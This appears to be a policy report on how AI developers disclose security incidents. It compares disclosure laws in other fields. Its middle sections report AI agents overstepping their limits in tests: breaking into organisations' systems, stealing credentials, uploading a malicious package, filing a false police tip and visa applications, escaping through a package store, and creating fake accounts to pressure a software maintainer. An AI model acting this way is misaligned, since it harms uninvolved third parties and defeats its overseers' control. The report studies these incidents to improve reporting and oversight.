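Blocking this path requires knowing which credentials the intruder holds and what they give access to. No single company knew all of this. Salesloft knew which tokens Drift had stored, Salesforce could help reconstruct the intruder's searches, and Cloudflare could read its own tickets. The warning therefore had to pass from one company to the next, and took 13 days to get from Salesloft's website to Cloudflare's customers.

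Cloudflare accounted for ten of those days, which it spent largely investigating and searching the tickets for keys. It replaced its own tokens as it found them, but it could not replace keys that customers held for other companies' services. Cloudflare could have sent a short message before the search was complete, advising customers to replace any credentials they had ever pasted into a ticket. Still, nobody has shown that the delay did any damage, and Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the 104 tokens.

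Salesloft's early notices were also wrong about who was affected. According to the company's updates in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, it first told customers that the problem did not affect anyone who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft corrected this on 27 August, according to Sophos (2025). A day later, Google confirmed that the intruder had used tokens from Drift's email connection as early as 9 August. For a week, some customers at risk had a written assurance that they were safe. Salesloft presumably believed it, since it had detected the problem only on the day of the first notice, but saying that it had not yet checked the other connections would have been more accurate and more useful.

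A list of current customers would not have been enough to reach everyone, either. SpyCloud, a security company, lost data although it had already stopped using Drift. Sophos, another security company, found that its core systems were unaffected but that a third party had held support data on 20 Sophos customers in an affected system.

### One flaw in many models

Many products run on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model may be present in every product built on it. Competing models may have it too. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable", meaning that a kind of flaw found in one system is often present in another.

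Suppose a researcher finds that an oddly formatted request makes one company's assistant reveal other people's files. The same request might work on three competitors' assistants, and on products that run on any of the four models. The researcher knows the exact request and which models it works on, and the other developers need both facts to test their own systems. But Longpre and Appel say that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when other firms are also affected.

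Instructions for reproducing a flaw in an AI model are more useful than a description of it. A company can check a list to see whether it installed a bad TanStack version, but no list could show in advance which models share a newly found flaw, so each developer has to test its own. Companies that build on another developer's model usually cannot retrain it, but once they know about the flaw, they can remove the model's access to a tool or require a person to approve certain actions.

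The evidence for this path is thinner than for shared software and stolen credentials. Longpre and Appel do not quantify "often", and they are arguing for a reporting system they helped to design. The slides for the underlying paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, recommend that developers set up disclosure programmes to coordinate work on "universally transferable flaws". Instructions for reproducing a flaw would also help an attacker, so Longpre and Appel want a coordination centre to send reports to affected companies first and the public later.

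### The same control failure at another developer

Two developers can make the same mistake without sharing a supplier, a model or a password. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got out through the company's package store. Another developer may use a different package store and wrongly trust it in the same way.

That developer would need to know which barrier failed, what the staff had assumed about it, and what the early warning signs were. Often only the company where the incident happened has this information, especially after a near miss, when there is no victim to ask questions. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says companies often investigate AI security incidents internally and the practical knowledge stays with them. The proposed exchange would look for control failures that recur across companies, with the stated aim of reducing systemic risk.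 Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Nobody knows how many incidents such sharing would prevent. Anthropic has had events similar to OpenAI's, but that does not show that a report from one company would have protected the other. Companies also need time to apply what they learn. Before the TanStack attack, OpenAI had already responded to an incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library, and was rolling out new settings for installing packages, including a minimum age for new releases. The two devices that the TanStack malware reached had not yet received the settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Companies are unlikely to act faster on a competitor's report than on an incident of their own.

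### What a shorter exposure window is worth

The exposure window is the time from when the first organisation learns of a danger to when a dependent organisation acts on it. An invented example illustrates how much the window's length could matter.

Suppose 200 organisations depend on one supplier, and intruders have stolen something from it that they can use against any of the 200. Each organisation has a 1% chance of being compromised each day until it acts. If none of them acts for *d* days, each has a 0.99^*d* chance of avoiding compromise, so the expected number of compromises is 200 × (1 − 0.99^*d*).

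The formula gives about 101 compromises with a 70-day window, the median researchers have measured for current disclosures, and about 6 with a 3-day window. At first, each day of delay adds roughly two victims. The daily increase then falls slowly because fewer organisations remain unharmed.

The constant 1% risk is the least realistic part of the example. The known thefts from Salesforce accounts had ended by about 18 August 2025, two days before Salesloft detected the problem, so even an instant notice would have come too late to prevent them. The malicious TanStack code reached Grafana Labs in only a minute. The example better fits the period after a theft, when an intruder has many stolen keys and may try any of them on any day until the owner replaces it. Even then, the risk could fall as the intruder loses interest or jump when the intruder sells the keys.

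### When one attacker goes after everyone

So far the example assumes that what happens to each of the 200 dependents is unrelated to what happens to the others. Under that assumption the total is fairly predictable. With a 70-day window, it would fall between about 87 and 115 roughly 95% of the time.

Now suppose a single attacker has a 1% chance each day of launching a campaign that hits every dependent that has not yet acted. Each organisation faces the same odds as before, so the average is still 101 compromises, but the result is now either none or 200.

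| | 70-day window | 3-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises, in both cases | 101 | 6 |
| Chance of 150 or more with separate attackers | Less than one in a billion | Less than one in a billion |
| Chance of 150 or more with one common attacker | 51% | 3% |

When organisations face the same attacker, a faster notice makes it more likely that everyone has acted before the campaign starts, though it does not make the campaign smaller. In this example, the chance of losing all 200 falls from about one in two to one in 34.

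The Drift thefts looked much more like the work of a common attacker. Google's Austin Larsen, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said the intruder had used a software tool to automate the theft from each organisation. But the intruder was blocked at Okta, which sells login systems, despite having a valid stolen token, because Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. Real losses therefore fall between the two extremes, and depend partly on how much the dependents' defences differ.

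Two hundred compromises in one week would probably also do more damage than the same number spread over several years. The victims would compete for the same few investigators. Salesloft and Grafana Labs, for example, both hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Customers would also find it harder to switch to a supplier that was still working.

### Why a company may keep quiet

A company that sends a warning bears much of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the recipients. Suppose a warning would cost the sender $1 million in lost business and save $20,000 for each of 200 organisations that depend on it. Those organisations would gain $4 million in total, so the warning is worth sending, but a sender that considers only its own accounts will stay silent. Economists call a benefit to people other than the decision-maker a positive externality.

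Companies that disclose incidents sometimes lose business. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied data from its systems. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected dataset, which included names and email addresses but no passwords. The next day, OpenAI told the public about the incident and said it had stopped using Mixpanel.

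Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as well as Drift, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity on the main platform. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September.

Disclosure did not cause all of this, because OpenAI and Salesforce were reacting to the breaches themselves. They might have reacted more harshly if they had heard about the breaches from somebody else. The harm a company suffers from disclosing is the difference between what happens when it discloses and what would have happened if it had kept quiet. When the victims are going to find out anyway, that harm may be small, or the company may even be better off for disclosing.

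A company has the strongest incentive to keep quiet when nobody outside would otherwise learn of the event, as with a near miss or an agent that escaped its limits without harming anyone. Silence then has almost no downside for the company, while a report would teach its competitors the most, so each developer would do best by reading everyone else's reports without sending any of its own.

Some companies share this information anyway. Cloudflare published the network addresses the intruder had used so that other organisations could search their logs for them. But Cloudflare also sells security services, and a candid account of an incident can help attract customers. A developer has less to gain commercially from disclosing that its agents got past its own controls.

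### If many recipients do nothing

A notice helps only if the recipient acts on it. Many may not, because they are short of staff, miss the email or assume it concerns someone else.

This reduces the benefit but does not remove it. If half of the 200 dependents in the example act after 3 days and the other half wait for 70, the expected number of compromises falls from 101 to about 53. If only one in ten acts early, it falls to about 92. The objection is stronger when the dependents face a common attacker, because the 100 organisations that waited 70 days in the first case still have about a one in two chance of all being compromised in a single campaign.

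Recipients can also act quickly and still make mistakes. Grafana Labs began replacing credentials on the day of the TanStack attack and wrongly believed that it had found them all. The TanStack advisory had rightly told affected users to replace every credential that the installation could reach, but each company had to work out for itself which credentials those were.

Governments can order some recipients to act. The US government lists weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit and sets dates by which federal agencies must deal with them. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)*, the date for the TanStack compromise was 10 June, 27 days after the intruder first used Grafana Labs' missing credential. That much time may suit a flaw that is slow to repair, but it is far too long for a stolen key.

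Sometimes the supplier can act on everyone's behalf. When Salesloft cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, it protected customers who never read the notice. But customers who managed their own keys to other services had to cancel those keys themselves, and Salesloft was still telling them that day that they were not affected.

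## How much do companies disclose today?

According to Manifold Security's count of public disclosures, companies that disclose an incident involving an AI agent typically do so more than two months after the agent's first harmful action, and most don't fully explain the cause. Private notices matter more to the people at risk but are harder to count, and incidents that companies keep entirely to themselves don't appear in any count.

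### Fifty-nine public incidents

Manifold keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, it held 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, ranging from escapes from test environments to compromises of shared software. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. It also reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and gave the agent's exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

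Manifold also looked for what it calls "core details" of the agent's setup. These include the model and version, the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any task) and the reasoning settings, which affect how much a model works through a problem before answering. IT Brew reports that 92% of the core details "were not entirely revealed". The wording suggests that a partial answer, such as a model's name without its version, counts as a gap. IT Brew doesn't list the other details or say whether some count for more.

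Developers need these details to reproduce an agent's behaviour, but a company whose database the agent copied mostly does not. The 92% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well companies warn their victims. A company could get a perfect score for a thorough blog post even if it never contacted the owner of the database.

The 70-day median is also a poor measure of the exposure window. Manifold counts from the agent's first action, which the company may not discover for weeks, to public disclosure. The company may have privately warned the people affected before then. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may often need to contact a product's users before telling the public.

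The 70-day figure is probably too low for another reason. An incident that began on 1 September 2026 could enter the October ledger only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days. The ledger was still missing recent incidents that took longer to disclose, and all those that nobody will ever disclose. Manifold sells AI security products and benefits when buyers worry about agents, but the gaps in its data would tend to make companies look faster to disclose than they are.

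### Finding out and telling

Three recent incidents in Anthropic's own tests have enough dates to show separately how long the company took to notice them and how long it took to tell anyone. There aren't enough dates to do this for a fourth incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the operator found it | First private notice to an affected party | First publication |
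|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | No known date | No known date | By October |

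OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its test records two days later and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This is a rare documented case of one developer's disclosure leading another to discover its own incidents. The disclosure did not need much technical detail to have this effect, because Anthropic only had to learn what kind of thing to look for.

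Anthropic sent notices three or four days after it learned of the break-ins, and published three days after that. But the earliest break-ins dated from April, so at least 88 days passed between the first break-in and the first notice. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Evidence can be lost during such a delay. The Mitiga executive who criticised the US agencies' guidance in TechRadar points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. On 27 July, those logs would go back only to 28 April. Unless the first break-in happened in the last few days of April, a typical victim would already have lost its earliest records of the attack when Anthropic got in touch.

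The false police tip shows the same pattern. A Claude model doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a tip on a page about an unsolved homicide, claiming to have seen someone nearby who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. The police spam filter caught the message. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have brought the notice forward by six days, while earlier detection could have saved more than two months.

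*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them.

News outlets disagree about when this happened. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 of the applications in August 2025, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them in August 2026. The later date fits better with the other accounts, which mention May and August without a year. If the earlier date were right, the State Department would have heard about those applications about 14 months after they were filed, instead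 of about two.

According to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. It therefore took roughly one to two weeks to contact the State Department, longer than after the July discovery. Anthropic considered the later incidents much less severe, which may explain the difference.

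Other developers' delays look similar in length, though they are harder to divide up. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

In the UK institute's test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes this and reports no resulting harm. Because the institute was testing Anthropic's model, both organisations had something to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* appears to describe the same test, in which the model was deliberately given internet access and ran without its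 cyber safeguards.

The institute also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Few disclosures include such an experiment. The results are valuable to other developers but take time to produce, and the maintainer of the software project could have started removing the code without them.

### What Anthropic included and left out

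Anthropic's July account is detailed by the standards of Manifold's ledger. Anthropic names two released models and describes the third as an internal research model. It also explains the immediate cause, a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, about internet access. As a result, the models had a live connection while their instructions said they had none.

The account also includes the effects on victims. In the most serious case, a model copied credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used its credentials. Anthropic notified that company and PyPI's staff, but does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

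Even a company's full explanation of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. Its later post still blamed operational security, but added two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way towards convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic would have filled in a single "root cause" field differently each time. A reader who saw only the first explanation might have checked a test environment's network settings but not the model's training.

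In October, Anthropic deliberately disclosed less. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the new incidents into four types of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. The public learned about the visa applications from the State Department and about the false tip from the Philadelphia police.

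This division of labour has some merit because it lets the affected organisation decide whether to identify itself, but it makes the public account depend on which victims choose to speak. For example, a university whose server a Claude model had exploited remained unnamed, so other universities that use the same analysis tool would need a private warning to know they should check it.

### Whether outsiders can report a problem

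Some incidents come to light because an outsider finds a flaw and tells the company. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined whether AI companies make this possible through vulnerability disclosure policies, which state where outsiders can report flaws and which kinds the company will accept. These policies cover reports made to the company, so even a good one doesn't guarantee that the company will warn anyone else.

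The researchers took 264 companies from lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for policies in the standard contact files that some websites carry, on platforms where companies pay for reports of flaws, through search engines, and on each company's own site. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Two of the 96 may have gone out of business, but leaving them out barely changes the percentage.

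Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Of those policies, 71% covered prompt injection, but only 27% covered jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and 17% covered hallucination (when a model makes something up). A security team could be overwhelmed by reports of wrong answers, so excluding hallucinations is understandable. Excluding jailbreaks is riskier because the same trick may work on several companies' models, and the person who finds one may have nowhere to report it.

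The 18% figure probably understates how many companies would act on an AI flaw. A policy that never mentions AI may still cover a request that makes a chatbot leak private files, since the leak is a security problem whatever caused it. But Gartner's lists favour companies its analysts have noticed, and smaller ones may be less likely to have a policy. Piao and colleagues studied what companies wrote, so their results don't show how often companies answered reports.

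Longpre and colleagues surveyed the forms of 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the CERT coordination centre's form at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity matters most to people who could lose a job or a contract by reporting.

Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, and eight provide for coordination with other organisations. Only OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content offered neither. The eight may not always coordinate in practice, because the same researchers found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. The researchers chose the most prominent systems, and they had an interest in finding shortcomings because they were designing their own system, FLARE-AI, to fix them. However, others can easily check what each form asks for and whether it allows anonymity.

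### The incidents nobody has published

Public lists of incidents depend on what companies are willing to disclose as well as on how their agents behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and 21 of them came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Readers can't tell from the list whether Anthropic's models misbehave unusually often or Anthropic writes more down. METR also selected from its own test results, including only 18 incidents although it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

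Estimates of the total depend heavily on what counts as one incident. The visa applications, for example, could be counted as one incident, two or 20. The Mitiga executive found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but estimated that there were likely more than 80 incidents. Both figures are based on published material, so much of the gap may come from how incidents are counted.

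Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*). That is far more than the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger, but dividing one number by the other would not give a disclosure rate, because an episode under examination may turn out to be an agent cheating on a test, or nothing at all.

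Victims' reports could in principle provide an independent check on developers' disclosures. If victims often detected agents' intrusions themselves, researchers could compare the two sets of reports and estimate how many intrusions both had missed. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but many victims do not. India's national cyber incident agency, CERT-In, said that several AI developers had told it that models had reached Indian organisations' live systems. According to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, all of those cases came to light through the developers, and none of the organisations seemed to have noticed. CERT-In's advisory named neither the developers nor the victims, so such incidents may be missing from public ledgers even though an authority knows about them.

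Anthropic's wider search is the best evidence against there being many hidden serious incidents, at least at that company. The search began with 141,006 test runs, which contained three incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and the total had risen to four. In October, Anthropic said that extending the search had turned up only milder cases. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic designed the search and decided what counted as severe. The search also cannot show what happened at developers that have not looked for incidents.

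Knowing a company's internal rules for reporting incidents would help outsiders judge what it means when the company reports none. The US congressman Greg Casar raised these rules in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. He said that its protocols for telling its leadership, affected parties and the government about incidents were among the matters still outstanding after its reply of 24 August. A month without reported incidents would be modest evidence that nothing had happened if staff had to report every unauthorised access, but hardly any evidence if the decision was left to whoever was on call.

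## Does compulsory disclosure reduce harm in other fields?

Nobody has measured whether disclosing AI security incidents reduces harm, because no common rule has been in force long enough to study. Other fields have longer records. US laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen seem to have reduced identity theft slightly, at least in the laws' early years. Software companies seem to fix flaws sooner once the flaws are public. Aviation has a widely admired reporting system, but it is voluntary, and its effect on accidents is hard to separate from the effects of other safety improvements.

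### Data-breach laws and identity theft

California introduced the first US breach-notification law in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. The laws require organisations to notify people whose personal data has leaked. People who get a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit record so that nobody can borrow in their name. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

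Because the states passed their laws in different years, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using identity theft complaints made from 2002 to 2009 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

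In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true figure could be quite different. When they analysed complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the estimate fell to about 4% and was only marginally significant. The clearest reduction came about a year after a state adopted its law, and stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

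The laws may have reduced identity theft by more than 6% among the people they were meant to help. The complaints covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets, and company data breaches accounted for at most 35% of known cases. If the whole 6.1% reduction came from that 35%, identity theft caused by breaches fell by at least 17%.

Many people did not act on their notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring. Few letters said which data the thief had taken, which probably made people less likely to act. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) also suggests that the content of a notice may matter.

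### Who gets the notice

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without the provision, with identity theft complaints that had followed a similar path before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in complaints between the real state and its synthetic control after adoption.

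| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty to notify when a thief takes encrypted data and its key | −11.5% |
| Duty to notify even if the company thinks harm is unlikely | +4.9% |

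The results suggest that reporting to organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer helps, but they don't show why. A regulator may have used the reports to investigate, or companies may have become more careful because they did not want to face one.

The result for time limits provides little evidence about the deadlines of a few days that people propose for AI incidents. Most of the state limits were 45, 60 or 90 days, and Kesari compared having any limit with the usual requirement to avoid "unreasonable delay". The synthetic controls also matched the real states much less closely, on average, for this provision than for the others.

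The increase in the last row is surprising. Kesari finds little evidence that it occurred because more notices led more people to file complaints. Another possible explanation is that people stop paying attention when they receive many warnings about minor breaches. If that is the reason, requiring AI companies to notify customers of every small anomaly could do some harm.

### Whether the benefit lasted

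Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) are more pessimistic in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* They used a non-profit organisation's records of breaches from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant change in the number of breaches or of records compromised, whichever type of law a state had. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, but they found no significant change in it over the whole period.

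The number of known breaches is a poor test of these laws because, as Romanosky and colleagues pointed out, the laws force companies to reveal breaches that would otherwise have stayed out of the statistics. If a law prevented ten breaches and exposed ten others, the count would stay the same.

That objection doesn't apply to identity theft, where the disagreement is harder to resolve. Kesari used FTC complaints, as did Vaaler and Greenwood, but the two studies used different methods and reached different conclusions. All three studies may also miss some of the benefit. From 2003, a company with customers across the country had to obey California's law for its Californian customers. If it improved its security as a result, it also protected people in states that had no law yet, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

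*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on whether breached companies lose sales, calls the effectiveness of data breach disclosure laws "far from settled". There is reasonably good evidence that the laws bring a small early benefit, but only weak evidence that it lasts.

### Software flaws and patches

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell only the vendor or make the flaw public. The law usually doesn't require publication, but for the vendor it is effectively compulsory disclosure, because the vendor can't prevent it.

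*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how long vendors took to release patches, using data from SecurityFocus, a security website, and the CERT coordination centre. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was private, and a 2.5% chance once it was public, disclosure would cut the median wait from 69 days to about 27. Real vendors are less regular, but the effect would still be far larger than any in the identity theft studies.

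Publicity may not be the only reason vendors patch faster. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data released by Arora and colleagues and contrasted the curve with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. A simple plot does not adjust for differences between flaws, and researchers may go public when a vendor is slow. But the result seems to depend on how the analyst makes those adjustments. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure, which provides some separate support for compulsion.

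A faster patch may not reduce harm, since users still have to install it and attackers can read the disclosure too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully public flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and finds that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. This supports telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

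### The SEC's rule

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents. The rule was meant to "enhance and standardize" what investors learn (SEC, 2023), so protecting customers was not its main purpose.

The SEC's cyber rule seems to have increased disclosure. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) reports that the law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024, and found that disclosed incidents had risen by 60%. The analysis had no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect a rise in attacks.

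Many of the disclosures contained little detail. CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC* reports that fewer than 10% addressed the incident's material impact. This may be partly because companies filed early. Debevoise (2024), another law firm, found that the first 11 companies to report under the rule tended to file before they had worked out the financial effects. An early filing with gaps is not necessarily a failure if the company fills them in later.

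The cost to companies was smaller than many had feared. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* cites the consultancy FGS Global, which found that share prices were down an average of 2.1% after the first week of trading. At 16 companies they had risen by more than 0.5%. This is modest evidence against the claim that disclosure ruins companies, but AI developers without listed shares may worry more about losing customers. None of these figures shows whether the rule prevented attacks or helped victims.

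### How aviation handles a report

US airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. People who work in aviation can also report mistakes and hazards voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA handed the running of this system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots. It works as follows:

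1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It returns the slip carrying the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
4. If the FAA hears about a rule violation from another source, the reporter can produce the slip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.
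5. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

The reporter gets something valuable in return, and the FAA gives up little because it can still act on what it learns from other sources.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) calls the aviation reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, regularly identifies hazards, and has provided information that no other source had. This is good evidence that people in aviation learn from the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

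To find out whether NASA's reporting system made flying safer, a researcher would need to study similar flights whose crews could not file reports, but the system has covered the whole country from the start. Over the same decades, airlines bought better aircraft, improved training and installed collision-warning equipment, which could also have made flying safer. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when crews come to trust NASA more.

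The US railway regulator set up a scheme modelled on this system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven dimensions and drew conclusions for AI.

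| Dimension | Main options | What Wei and Heim conclude for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | One system rarely serves both well, so AI may need several |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users, victims; regulators or others | Collect reports from many parties, since knowledge is scattered along the supply chain |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Different types may need different treatment |
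| How far the danger got | From a hazard to actual harm | Accept near misses, and don't punish people for reporting their own |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Consider mandates for severe harm, and voluntary channels for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Consider optional anonymity for people who fear retaliation |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Agree on ways to investigate incidents and pass on lessons |

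The first row explains much of the rest. Companies are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing reports to an agency that can fine them, but without that power an agency will struggle to hold them responsible. Aviation deals with this by using separate systems for collecting voluntary reports and for enforcement.

Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe incidents soon after discovering them and to add their findings later. They also stress clear definitions. When US car safety rules were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the faults were safety problems. One later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed.

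They support their case for reporting near misses partly with a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only serious cases would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

These lessons are more useful for designing a reporting system than for showing that reporting works. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established systems, and did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. They also left out attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so their conclusions apply better to an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server than to the theft of a model.

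### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI incidents is that notices help when they reach someone who can act. In Kesari's results, notifying regulators and credit agencies seems to have added to the benefit of notifying consumers, and notices of software flaws go to the people who can write the patch. AI incident notices will often go to companies with security staff, who can cancel a stolen access token and end that particular danger, whereas a consumer can't change a stolen date of birth. The benefit could therefore be larger than the 6% in the identity theft studies, though nobody has tested this.

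Shared lessons are also more useful when the same failures keep happening. There are early signs that this is happening in AI. Anthropic did not find out that its models had broken into three organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

The recipient's reputation probably matters too. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, although this may be because CERT handled the more serious ones. NASA's independence helped to win pilots' trust. But the FAA's promise protects individuals from losing their licences, while an AI company may worry more about lawsuits and competitors. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, partly because of that competition and partly because the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes.

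AI also has too few known incidents for anyone to detect a modest benefit. Manifold's ledger listed 59. A 6% reduction would remove three or four, while chance alone could easily move such a count by eight in either direction. Researchers comparing two equal periods would need roughly 2,000 incidents in the first to distinguish a 6% fall from chance, even if nothing else changed.

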